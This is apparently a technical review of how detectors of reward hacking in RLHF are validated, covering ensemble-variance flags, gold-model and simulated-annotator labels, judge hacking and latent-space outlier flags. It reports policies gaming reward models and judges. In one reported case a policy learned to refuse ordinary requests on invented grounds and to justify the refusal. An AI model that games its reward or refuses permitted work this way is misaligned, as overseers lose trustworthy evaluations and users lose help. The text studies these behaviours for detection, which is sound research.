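$$R(x,y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i(x,y) \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big(r_i(x,y) - \bar r(x,y)\Big)^2$$

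Here $k$ is the number of proxies, $\bar r$ is their average score and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. To use the variance as a flag and count its false positives, a study could proceed as follows:

1. Take prompts that played no part in training. For each, sample one output from a checkpoint of the policy and several baseline outputs from the SFT model.
2. For each proxy $i$, compute the gain $\Delta_i$, which is its score for the output minus its average score for the baselines. Flag the output if the average gain is positive and the variance of the $k$ gains exceeds a threshold.
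3. Compute the gold gain $G$ in the same way, using the gold model.
4. Under the baseline rule, count a flagged output as a false positive if $G > 0$ and as a correct flag otherwise. Count unflagged outputs too, since recall and the false positive rate need them.

The threshold can be set from SFT outputs alone, for example at the level that 5% of them exceed. The flag then stays label-free, because the gold model is used only to evaluate it.

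The subtraction in step 2 removes the arbitrary constant in each model's scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that these constants cause problems for ensembles because they can differ between members. Two proxies could rank every answer identically and still show a large variance, and the prompt rather than the answer would trigger a flag based on raw scores.

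Suppose the variance threshold is 0.3, and five proxies estimate one answer's gain as 2.1, 1.9, 2.3, 2.0 and 0.2. The variance is 0.58, so the flag marks the answer. If the gold gain is 0.8, this is a false positive. For another answer, all five gains lie between 2.0 and 2.2, so the variance is close to zero and the flag does not mark it. If the gold gain of that answer is −0.6, it is a missed exploit.

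The procedure needs several baseline outputs because the label can depend on which one is used. Gao and colleagues print some best-of-n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" An answer about tornadoes had a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The policy's first sample, a confused passage about mussels and clams, had a gold score of −0.52, and another sample, about a pipe, had a gold score of −0.02. The tornado answer is an improvement over the first sample, so a flag on it is a false positive, but it is an exploit if the pipe answer is the baseline.

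Five proxies also give a poor estimate of the variance. Hahami and colleagues put the estimate's relative error at about 71% for normally distributed scores, and reducing this to 20% would take 51 proxies. The flag will therefore make some mistakes by chance. If an answer's true variance is half the threshold, the estimate from five proxies will still exceed the threshold about 9% of the time. If the true variance is twice the threshold, the flag will miss the answer about 26% of the time. Some of the false positives in such a study would thus come from the small ensemble rather than from using disagreement as a signal, and repeating the count with larger ensembles would show how many.

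### What the published studies count

The simulations give every sampled answer a gold score, then average the scores. The win rates of Coste and colleagues come closest to a count of individual outputs. With noisy labels and PPO, the gold model scored the policy trained with the variance penalty above policies trained on a single proxy for 63% of prompts. However, the win rate does not separate the answers that a variance flag would have marked from the rest.

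The whole-run results give some indirect evidence. Coste and colleagues found that, at every KL penalty they tried, the variance penalty matched or improved on the final gold score from a single proxy, so any loss from suppressing good answers was at least offset by gains elsewhere. But a large share of the flags could still have been wrong. A penalty on most unusual answers, good and bad, would keep the policy near the SFT model and could prevent a collapse much as early stopping does.

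Studies from 2026 still validate this way. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trains policies on rubrics, which are checklists of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. The curves show clearly when the gold score began to fall, but many individual answers after step 240 may still have been improvements.

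Recent work on uncertainty-aware reward models looks at individual outputs, though usually not outputs from an optimised policy. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model to predict a range of plausible rewards, and treat a wide range as a sign that the score is unreliable. They test this by keeping the half of a held-out dataset with the narrowest ranges. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated answers, the mean squared error on this half was 0.38, compared with 1.48 for randomly chosen answers scored by a model without uncertainty estimates.

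This shows that a narrow range indicates a trustworthy score. Counting false positives also requires knowing how many answers with wide ranges had scores that were about right or too low. Only overestimates can be exploits, but squared error doesn't distinguish them from underestimates. The test data also come from the same source as the training data. Pan and colleagues warn that distribution shift during policy optimisation may weaken the method, and they leave broader tests in online RLHF to future work.

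*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing such reward models, deliberately leaves out policy optimisation because the details of PPO and similar algorithms would blur the comparison. This is sensible for ranking uncertainty estimates, but an exploit flag has to work on the outputs that this choice excludes. *Whether or Where?* (2026) comes closer by comparing the proxy's ranking of a fixed pool of best-of-n candidates with their true utility. Adding a flag to such a pool would take little extra work and would give most of the count described above.

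Outside language models, Singha counts individual exploits. The method lowers an action's value when value estimates or simulated annotators disagree about it. In a grid world with traps that give a misleading reward, it cut trap visits over the last 100 episodes from about 4,290 to 274. The average reward per episode was 1.23, although the remaining trap visits alone should have added about 11 per episode and reaching the goal gives 10. Unless the step penalties were large, the agent must seldom have reached the goal. Counting avoided traps without counting lost successes leaves out the harm that false positives do.

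None of these studies appears to report the share of flagged outputs that a gold model scores above the baseline. Gold-model scoring takes too little compute to explain the omission. Coste and colleagues generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them all with the proxy and the gold model in about 700 GPU-hours, or roughly 18,000 answers per GPU-hour. Labelling 1% of those answers by hand would take 125,000 human judgements.

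An answer also gets the same gold score every time, so researchers can compare two flags on identical labels, or change a threshold and recount without collecting new data. They can score every checkpoint to see how the false positive rate changes as the policy learns. With thousands of flagged outputs, even fairly rare types of false positive would appear often enough to study. A sample of 1,000 flagged outputs from separate prompts gives a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

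### Errors that the reward models share

The gold model's labels are correct by definition when the test is whether a flag detects a proxy's departures from a known target, because the gold model is that target. If the gold model stands in for people, however, its own errors matter. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any overoptimisation that arises because the labels differ from what people actually want.

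In their riddle example, the correct answer, "A sponge", had a gold score of 0.48. A long-winded answer about potholes, which ranked first after 30,000 samples, had a gold score of 0.55 and a proxy reward of 0.95. A person would call the pothole answer an exploit, but the simulation scores it as better than the correct answer, so a flag on it would count as a false positive.

A gold model may also be only slightly better than the proxies it grades. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger model, T5-XXL, to evaluate policies trained on smaller T5 reward models. On summaries, it predicted held-out human preferences 79.5% of the time, against 71.4% for the best of the smaller sizes. On a helpfulness dialogue dataset, the figures were 71.5% and 69.2%. The researchers worried that the models' errors might be correlated because all of them had learned from the same preference data, so they added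 another judge, a prompted language model that had not seen that data.

The InfoRM simulation has a similar overlap. Its gold model learned from 20,000 AlpacaFarm preference pairs, and the proxies then learned from new answers to the same 20,000 instructions. Miao and colleagues present the common source as an advantage, because it keeps the data consistent between stages. But it also means that a prompt unfamiliar to the proxies is likely to be unfamiliar to the gold model. (For their outlier flags they relied on GPT-4's verdicts and not on this gold model.)

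Models trained separately can still make the same errors. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared an open reward model with GPT-4 Turbo on a public set of human preferences. Where the reward model matched the human choice both before and after training on this dataset, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human on 86% of pairs. Where the reward model was wrong both times, that figure fell to 34%. Bad human labels probably explain part of this gap, since *SEAL* also traces some of the disagreement to ambiguous pairs. Still, using GPT-4 Turbo as a second model would have confirmed many of the reward model's departures from human preference.

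Ensemble members can share errors, and then the flag fails. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, using five pretraining runs and five fine-tuning runs from each. Models from the same pretraining run overrated the outputs that the others scored highest. Ensembles drawn from different pretraining runs worked better, but every member still gave good scores to some exploits. In one example, all the reward models gave a good score to a long reply that didn't answer the user. Coste and colleagues used the less diverse type of ensemble, whose members start from the same pretrained model.

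Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why disagreement cannot reveal such errors. Suppose each of $J$ reward models makes an error with two independent parts: a part $c$ that all of them share and a part $u$ of its own. Then the error of their average score and their expected disagreement $D$ are

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

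Disagreement between reward models does not reflect the error they share. If five models have no shared error and individual errors of variance 1, their disagreement is 0.8, but the variance of their average's error is only 0.2. If they instead have a shared error of variance 1 and individual errors of variance 0.1, their disagreement falls to 0.08 while the variance of the average's error rises to 1.02. A variance flag, which measures disagreement, would therefore tend to fire in the harmless first case and miss the harmful second one.

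No analysis of the reward models' scores alone can correct an error that all the models share. If every model overrates an answer by 2 points, the scores are the same as if the answer were 2 points better. Adding more models helps only with their individual errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that optimising against an ensemble of $n$ unbiased proxies approaches the best achievable gold reward, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The result does not cover a bias that all the proxies share.

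Disagreement without serious error is the more likely source of false positives, and it seems to be common. Eisenstein and colleagues found that two reward models from different pretraining runs ranked different candidates first out of 16 more than half the time, although their accuracy on ordinary test data was nearly the same. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its error.

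Shared errors distort recall more than they distort the share of wrong flags. Suppose 200 of 1,000 outputs are exploits by human standards. Only some of the proxies score half of these exploits too high, and the flag catches 80 of those 100. Every reward model, including the gold model, scores the other half too high, and the flag catches 5 of them. It also marks 40 of the 800 good outputs.

| | By human standards | By the gold model |
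|---|---|---|
| Exploits | 200 | 100 |
| Exploits flagged | 85 | 80 |
| Recall | 43% | 80% |
| Flagged outputs counted as non-exploits | 40 of 125 | 45 of 125 |
| Share of wrong flags | 32% | 36% |

Using the gold model as the standard nearly doubles the apparent recall, because the gold model also misses most of the exploits that the flag misses. The share of wrong flags hardly changes, which is encouraging for a study of false positives, but this assumes that the gold model recognises good answers. If it also underrated unusual good answers, and scored half of the 40 below the baseline, the measured share of wrong flags would drop to 20%. Answers like the three-command Git one are at risk of being underrated, since they may be as unlike the gold model's training data as they are unlike the proxies'.

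An auditor could also mistake some of the random error in the gold score for shared errors that the flag missed. Afrin and Shihab prove that independent noise in a quality measure looks exactly like an error shared by the whole ensemble, while the ensemble's disagreement stays the same.

Afrin and Shihab's remedy is to measure quality twice, with two standards whose errors are independent. The covariance between the two sets of estimated errors then excludes the noise in either standard. This correction applies to variances, not counts of flags, but a study of flags could use the same idea by scoring every output with the gold model and checking a random sample, including both flagged and unflagged outputs, against another standard. Afrin and Shihab recommend standards that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge model, because two closely related language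 models are likely to make the same mistakes.

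## Validation with simulated annotators

Simulated annotators choose between two answers, so they suit the baseline rule, under which a flag is a false positive if the annotator prefers the flagged output to the baseline output. Unlike a gold reward model, a simulated annotator needs no training on preference data, and it costs far less than a human annotator. However, the false-positive count is only as reliable as the annotator's agreement with people on flagged outputs, which may be lower than on ordinary answers.

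### How AlpacaFarm builds its annotators

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, wanted researchers to be able to develop RLHF methods on simulated feedback and then apply the lessons to human feedback. Their procedure has five steps:

1. They fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 10,000 demonstrations, then sample pairs of answers from this SFT model for another 10,000 instructions.
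2. They write 13 annotators. Five run on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The prompts differ in format and worked examples, and two of them tell GPT-4 to favour long and short answers respectively. The order of the two answers is random.
3. They flip 25% of the labels for training. In practice they replace half of the labels with coin tosses, which has the same effect and halves the cost. A thousand labels then cost $6, compared with $300 for crowdworkers.
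4. They train a proxy on the noisy labels and optimise policies against it.
5. The same 13 annotators, now without flips, compare each policy's answers to 805 instructions with Davinci003's answers. The share that the policy wins is its win rate.

The training and evaluation annotators therefore differ only in the random flips. Only departures from their shared preferences can count as exploits, so if a policy learns to write lists because the annotators like lists, the evaluation counts the lists as an improvement.

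### Agreement with people

The 13 simulated annotators agreed with the majority vote of three crowdworkers on 65% of pairs, and another crowdworker agreed with that majority on 66%. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with it on 68%.

By this test a simulated annotator is about as good as one more crowdworker, but one crowdworker is a weak standard for labelling flagged outputs. If 35% of labels were wrong at random, a flag with an actual false discovery proportion of 10% would appear to have one of 38%. Even with 1,000 flagged outputs, the Rogan–Gladen correction would leave a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The error rate may be lower in practice, because both answers in each AlpacaFarm pair came from the same SFT model, whereas an optimised output probably differs more from its baseline. Extra votes don't seem to help, since the majority of four simulated votes still differed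 from the majority of four human votes on 38% of pairs.

Dubois and colleagues put more weight on the ranking of methods. They ranked 11 systems by simulated and by human win rates, training their own methods on simulated feedback for the first ranking and human feedback for the second. The rank correlation was 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. Among only the methods they trained themselves, it was 0.94, the value that results when two neighbours in a ranking of six swap places. This is good evidence that the simulation can pick the better of two training methods, but weaker evidence about flags, because an error that affects all methods equally shifts a false discovery proportion without changing the ranking.

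A more worrying result is that PPO's gain in simulation did not appear when people judged the outputs. In simulation, PPO raised the win rate from 36.7% for the SFT model to 46.8%. With human judges, the best PPO policy trained on the noisy simulated labels won 43% of comparisons, against 44% for the SFT model. A study that used the simulated verdicts as gold labels would have counted many flags on this policy's outputs as false positives, although people did not prefer those outputs on average.

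### Noise and overoptimisation

With human labels, win rates rose and then fell as the policies' proxy reward increased. The 13 noisy simulated annotators reproduced this pattern. With a single GPT-4 prompt and deterministic output, win rates kept rising, and choosing the best of 1,024 samples looked much better than PPO, which contradicts the human data.

Dubois and colleagues attribute the difference partly to variability. One crowdworker's label differed from the majority of three others about 35% of the time. The figure was 43% for the noisy pool, 26% for the same pool without flips and 10% for the single GPT-4 prompt. But when they tested the two sources of variability separately, the flips mattered far more than the mix of annotators. Without flips, the 13 annotators showed no decline in best-of-n sampling either. They tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and chose 25% because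 it was the lowest that produced overoptimisation.

As in the gold-model simulations, the decline therefore depends partly on design choices, and so does the share of wrong flags that a study would measure. A matching curve also doesn't show that the individual exploits resemble those that human labels produce.

Training settings don't carry over from simulated to human feedback either. Dubois and colleagues settled on a KL penalty coefficient of 0.002 for simulated feedback and 0.02 for human feedback, partly because the proxy rewards had different scales. A flag threshold tuned on proxy rewards in simulation would probably need retuning too.

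The human annotators in the comparison were also a small, selected group. From 34 crowdworkers, they chose the 16 who agreed best with their own annotations, though in their discussion of limitations they give the number used for the validation as 13. They dropped one worker who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time. This may have been sensible quality control, but it slightly favours agreement between the human benchmark and the models being tested.

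### GPT-4 win rates as gold preference

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) used one simulated annotator, GPT-4 Turbo, as the gold measure. Direct alignment algorithms, such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), train the policy on preference pairs without fitting a separate proxy reward model. The researchers trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of summaries, using three algorithms and seven strengths of the KL constraint. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each model's summaries of 256 Reddit posts with the summaries in the dataset, in random order.

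Win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the SFT model. Under loose constraints, they often peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The researchers fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula, using the win rate in place of the gold score. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence, which Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n sampling, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a rise and fall but don't establish which formula is right. Each win rate is based on 256 comparisons, which gives it a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

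To count false positives, the annotator has to compare each flagged output with the SFT model's output for the same prompt. The individual verdicts behind each win rate are unsuitable because they compare outputs with the dataset's summary or, in AlpacaFarm, with Davinci003's answer. An output can improve on the SFT model's and still lose to that baseline, so counting every loss as an exploit would hide some of the flag's false positives.

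### Biases towards length, position and related models

The simulated annotators in AlpacaFarm preferred the longer answer 64% of the time, and people did so 62% of the time. The simulated annotators preferred answers with lists 63% of the time, and people 69%. Training on the simulated labels with PPO made answers longer, from an average of 278 characters for the SFT model to 638 after 20 steps and 863 after 80.

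Some of the added text was false. When asked who made Berlin, the SFT model replied that the German people did. The PPO policy gave a long history in which the Romans conquered the city and renamed it "Berlinium". A flag on this answer is correct, but a simulated annotator that scores longer answers higher and doesn't check facts would probably count the flag as a false positive. A hurried crowdworker might do the same, so agreement with crowdworkers does not rule out this error.

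Simulated annotators also favoured the first answer shown and answers from their own underlying model. Randomising the order stops position bias from favouring either side, but it turns the bias into label noise. If an annotator picks the first answer regardless of content in 20% of cases, half of those picks will be wrong. Asking for a verdict in both orders and setting aside contradictory ones exposes the bias, but requires twice as many verdicts.

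Favouritism towards a model is harder to measure. Compared with people, the simulated annotators gave GPT-4 and ChatGPT win rates against Davinci003 that were about nine points higher, and gave the SFT model one about eight points lower. Nine of the 13 annotators run on GPT-4 or ChatGPT and the other four on Davinci003, so own-model bias is a plausible explanation. But the annotators may have noticed real differences in quality that people missed. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) makes this objection to earlier studies of self-preference, since a strong model that prefers its own answer to a weak model's is often right.

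*Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for quality and found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers and found that harmful self-preference persists particularly on questions the judge answers badly, and that long reasoning before the verdict reduces it. When an annotator compares a policy with that policy's SFT model, this bias should largely cancel because both answers come from the same model line. The bias matters more when the policy's opponent comes from another family.

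### What optimisation does to a judge

These biases are modest on ordinary answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports production systems in which prompts optimised against a biased judge began to imitate the judge's phrasing. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) finds that a difference of degree in the judge can become a rule in the model trained on it. Where judges share a doubt, the trained model learns to refuse, and a jury of judges doesn't prevent this.

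Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured how often judges accepted wrong answers as training progressed, using school mathematics problems with known correct answers. The judges saw each solution without the reference answer, and their verdicts were the reward. In one pairing, a 0.5-billion-parameter policy trained against a 3-billion-parameter judge. The judge at first accepted 27% of the policy's wrong answers, and by steps 101–150 it accepted 86%. On held-out problems, the share of answers it accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. A 7-billion-parameter judge accepted fewer wrong answers, but its rate still rose from 16% to 47%.

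Suppose a study used the 3-billion-parameter judge to label flagged answers, treating wrong answers as exploits, and the judge recognised 80% of correct answers throughout training. At the start, a flag with a true false discovery proportion of 10% would have a measured proportion of 32%. Late in training, the measured proportion would be 86% for a perfect flag and 80% for a flag that marked only correct answers. The perfect flag would look worse because the judge now accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones. This is an extreme case, since the policy trained against this judge, but the same problem could occur if the gold annotator is a different model with similar weaknesses.

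*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, as the gold annotator. It labelled data for smaller judges, which then supplied rewards for training policies. When policies were trained on judges that gave a score without reasoning, the training judge's scores rose and the gold scores eventually fell, as is usual. Policies trained on judges that reasoned first earned high scores from both the training judge and the gold annotator.

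When the researchers read the answers behind this apparent success, they found that the strongest policy had learned to decline ordinary requests on invented grounds and to add text presenting the refusal as correct. This strategy appeared consistently in the 100 examples they inspected, and changing the gold annotator's prompt to target it did not help. The policy also beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons judged by GPT-4.1. A flag that marked these refusals would be correct, but both annotators would probably have counted most of the marks as false positives.

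Ordinary agreement tests did not reveal which judges would lead to reward hacking. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning had an agreement score of 87.8 with the gold annotator, and a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning had 85.9, yet only policies trained on judges without reasoning showed visible reward hacking under the gold annotator. Current models may resist this trick, but an agreement score on ordinary answers would not show whether they resist a new one.

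### Shared errors between annotators

A varied pool of annotators is less independent than its size suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, convert the average correlation $\bar\rho$ between judges' errors into an effective number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Their ten judges, built from five open models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. If the 13 AlpacaFarm annotators were equally correlated, they would be equivalent to about 3.7. Better judges can be more correlated. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly on 91–93% of pairs from one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

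The errors of frontier and open models had a correlation of only 0.07, so a weaker judge from another family may be a more useful check than a second frontier model. However, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language-model judges and a different kind of automatic grader, so changing the type of judge isn't always enough.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) describes a related problem that matters more as policies improve. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. As judges, models overrated weaker models and underrated stronger ones, because a judge marks a correct answer wrong when it gets the question wrong itself. If the flag and the simulated annotator are both prompted language models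 with the same gap in knowledge, the flag may mark a correct answer as suspicious and the annotator will confirm the mistake.

### How bias changes the comparison of flags

Consider a hypothetical annotator that labels 70% of padded exploits as improvements, because it likes length, and 10% of other exploits. It recognises 90% of ordinary improvements but only 10% of improvements that depend on a fact it has wrong. Three flags each mark 100 outputs:

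| Flag | Padded exploits | Other exploits | Ordinary improvements | Improvements the annotator misjudges | True share of wrong flags | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length rule | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20% | 62% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 10 | 50 | 40 | 0 | 40% | 48% |
| Prompted model from the annotator's family | 10 | 50 | 10 | 30 | 40% | 24% |

The length rule is the most precise flag but looks the worst, because the annotator counts 42 of its 60 padded exploits as improvements. The prompted model looks the best because the annotator shares its blind spot and misses 27 of its 30 mistakes on those answers. Annotator bias can therefore reverse the order of the flags, which a change in prevalence would not do. A developer who chose the best-looking flag in the last column would get one whose share of wrong flags is twice that of the length rule.

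Medical statisticians know this problem from diagnostic tests. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulates an extreme case of shared errors, in which a classifier no better than a coin toss is scored against a reference that is wrong 30% of the time, always on cases the classifier also gets wrong. At 50% prevalence, this classifier would appear to have a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%. Weaker dependence can also inflate recall. In a constructed example from *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, a correlation of 0.4 among diseased patients raised a test's apparent recall from 80% to 96%.

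*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* reviews methods for correcting a test's measured recall and false positive rate. These methods assume that the test and the reference err independently among cases with the same true status. Their errors are unlikely to be independent when the simulated annotators and the flags are built on similar models.

Error rates estimated on one model's answers may also be wrong for another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* measured $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. On mathematics questions, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. An SFT model and the policy after long training may differ as much as two different models do, so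 a study needs a new sample of trusted labels for each checkpoint it evaluates.

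## Validation with exploit labels from an AI judge

An AI judge can read a single output and decide whether it is an exploit, rather than choosing between two outputs as a simulated annotator does. Miao and colleagues used GPT-4 this way to validate two flags computed from model activations, one based on outliers in a reward model's latent space and the other on energy loss. They covered many models and datasets, but their labels don't show whether an output is better than the baseline, and they report most results as plots rather than error rates.

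### How InfoRM compresses an answer

An ordinary reward model's internal representation contains a great deal of information about an answer, much of it irrelevant to preference. InfoRM, the reward model that Miao and colleagues introduced in 2024, limits this information. Its encoder converts a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ into a mean $m$ and a spread $v$ for each of $k$ numbers (typically 128), then adds random noise to produce a latent vector:

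$$s = m(x,y) + v(x,y)\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

A small network $g$ turns $s$ into the reward. For each preference pair, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(g(s_w) - g(s_l)\big) + \kappa \sum_{y \in \{y_w,\,y_l\}} \mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(s \mid x,y)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\,\big]$$

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The second is the information bottleneck, which penalises the encoder when the latent vector differs from pure noise. Encoding any feature of the answer increases this penalty, so the encoder should discard details that don't help to predict which answer people preferred. It will still keep some information about length if annotators tended to choose longer answers.

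### From clusters of outputs to single outputs

Miao and colleagues noticed that, after training against an ordinary reward model, many of the policy's exploits lay far from the SFT model's outputs in InfoRM's latent space. Their first measure of this, the Cluster Separation Index (CSI), works on groups of outputs. An algorithm called DBSCAN sorts the policy's outputs into clusters $C_1, \dots, C_n$. For each cluster they find the centre $c_i$, measure its distance to the nearest SFT output, and weight that distance by the size of the cluster:

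$$\mathrm{CSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} |C_i| \cdot \min_{s \in S_{\text{SFT}}} \lVert c_i - s \rVert$$

If 900 outputs form a cluster 0.2 units from the nearest SFT output and another 100 form a cluster 5 units away, the CSI is 180 + 500 = 680. It would still be 680 if the 100 distant outputs were the policy's best answers. In a run on helpfulness prompts with an ordinary reward model, the CSI jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high, and outliers appeared in the latent space at the same time. The CSI could therefore help decide when to stop a run, but it does not identify which outputs are exploits.

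In the 2025 paper, Miao and colleagues replaced the CSI with a test that does apply to individual outputs. It has four steps:

1. Compute the latent vectors of many SFT outputs, and estimate their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$.
2. For each policy output, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the mean relative to how much SFT outputs vary in each direction:
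$$D^2 = (s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)$$
3. If SFT outputs follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution, their $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom. Convert $D^2$ into a p-value, the probability that an SFT output would lie at least this far out:
$$p = 1 - F_{\chi^2_k}(D^2)$$
4. Flag the output if $p < 0.01$. The share of outputs flagged is the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP).

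Scaling distance by the covariance matters because a small shift can be significant in a direction where SFT outputs hardly vary. On one model and dataset, Miao and colleagues found that exploits separated clearly from other outputs by Mahalanobis distance, which uses this scaling, but overlapped heavily with them by Euclidean distance.

### What the 1% threshold controls

At a threshold of 0.01, the flag marks 1% of outputs from the SFT distribution. This is not its false positive rate, because it doesn't cover good outputs that differ from SFT outputs, which reinforcement learning is supposed to produce.

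We can calculate what share of improved answers the flag would mark if they varied as much as SFT outputs do, but around a different mean. With 128 dimensions, SFT outputs have an average $D^2$ of 128, and the flag marks outputs above about 168. The shifts below are measured in a latent space rescaled so that SFT outputs have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. If the mean moves by a quarter of a standard deviation in every direction, the flag marks about 4% of the improved answers. It marks about 33% if the mean moves by half a standard deviation, and nearly all of them if it moves by a full one. A shift of three standard deviations in a single direction also gives a rate of only about 4%. The flag is therefore much more sensitive to improvements that change many features slightly than to those that change one feature.

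Suppose a fifth of a policy's good outputs are half-standard-deviation improvements and the rest resemble SFT outputs. The flag's false positive rate is then about 7%. If 2% of outputs are exploits and the flag catches 80% of them, about 82% of flags would be wrong, compared with 38% if the false positive rate really were 1%.

The 1% is approximate even for SFT outputs. Before the test, Miao and colleagues discard SFT outputs that lie too far from the centre, which makes the rest look more Gaussian. If real SFT outputs include more extreme cases than a Gaussian distribution would, the flag will mark more than 1% of them. The researchers also map the latent vectors in a way that makes exploits easier to distinguish as outliers, so the number of dimensions in the actual test may differ from 128.

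Indirect evidence suggests that the flag leaves many improvements unmarked. Policies trained on InfoRM kept a low MOP throughout training, and GPT-4 judged that they had improved on the SFT model. If a policy improves on many prompts and the flag marks few of its outputs, it can mark only a few of the improvements. But these policies learned from the same reward model that defines the latent space, and some were also penalized for moving away from SFT outputs in that space. A policy trained on a different reward model might find improvements that lie further from the SFT outputs in InfoRM's latent space. A low MOP also doesn't determine the false discovery proportion, because nearly all of the few outputs that the flag marks could be good.

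### Energy loss

The energy-loss flag uses the policy's activations instead of the reward model's. For a layer $\ell$ with input $h^{\text{in}}_\ell$ and output $h^{\text{out}}_\ell$, Miao and colleagues define

$$\Delta E_\ell = \lVert h^{\text{in}}_\ell \rVert_1 - \lVert h^{\text{out}}_\ell \rVert_1$$

where $\lVert h \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in $h$. If these values sum to 900 on entering the layer and 700 on leaving it, the energy loss is 200. The figure for an answer is the average over its tokens. Miao and colleagues use the final layer because the pattern there was the most consistent across models.

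They use energy loss mainly as a penalty during training:

$$\hat r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \eta\,\big|\Delta E^{\text{SFT}}(x) - \Delta E^{\text{policy}}(x)\big|$$

The penalty compares the policy's output with the SFT baseline's on the same prompt, but it measures how much the activations have changed, not whether the answer has improved. A developer would need a threshold to turn energy loss into a yes-or-no flag, and the paper says only that exploits have an "excessive" increase. A threshold set on SFT outputs would have the same limitation as InfoRM's 1%.

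Miao and colleagues support the flag with a theorem. It gives an upper limit on the mutual information between prompts and answers, which is a measure of how much the answers depend on the prompts:

$$I(X;Y) \le \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta E_\ell + \alpha_\ell)^2\big] + \log\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a positive constant and $\alpha_\ell$ is the average output energy minus the average input energy. The idea is that a policy exploiting its reward model reuses favoured patterns, so its answers depend less on the question. According to the paper, higher energy loss lowers the limit only when the energy loss is below $-\alpha_\ell$, and the effect above that point is an open question. But $-\alpha_\ell$ is the layer's average energy loss, so the argument covers outputs with below-average energy loss, whereas the flag is meant to catch outputs far above the average.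 A second theorem avoids this problem by using only the size of the layer's output, but it still limits an average over all prompts and answers, so it cannot show that any particular answer is an exploit.

The experiments are more persuasive. In three models, answers with very high energy loss depended less on their prompts, measured by how much harder the answer was to predict without the prompt. This check is useful because it involves neither GPT-4 nor InfoRM. But it doesn't settle whether the flag produces false positives, because some good answers also depend little on the exact prompt. For example, advice to call an ambulance suits many descriptions of an emergency.

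### GPT-4's exploit labels

For general dialogue, both flags rely on the same labelling method, which Miao and colleagues introduced in 2024. GPT-4 sees a user's query and one response. It answers "Yes" if the response is an exploit under any of three criteria, and otherwise "No" or "Invalid":

- **Redundancy:** the response severely repeats itself.
- **Over-caution:** it refuses a harmless request because of misplaced safety concerns.
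- **Deviation:** it contains a large amount of material that is irrelevant to the query.

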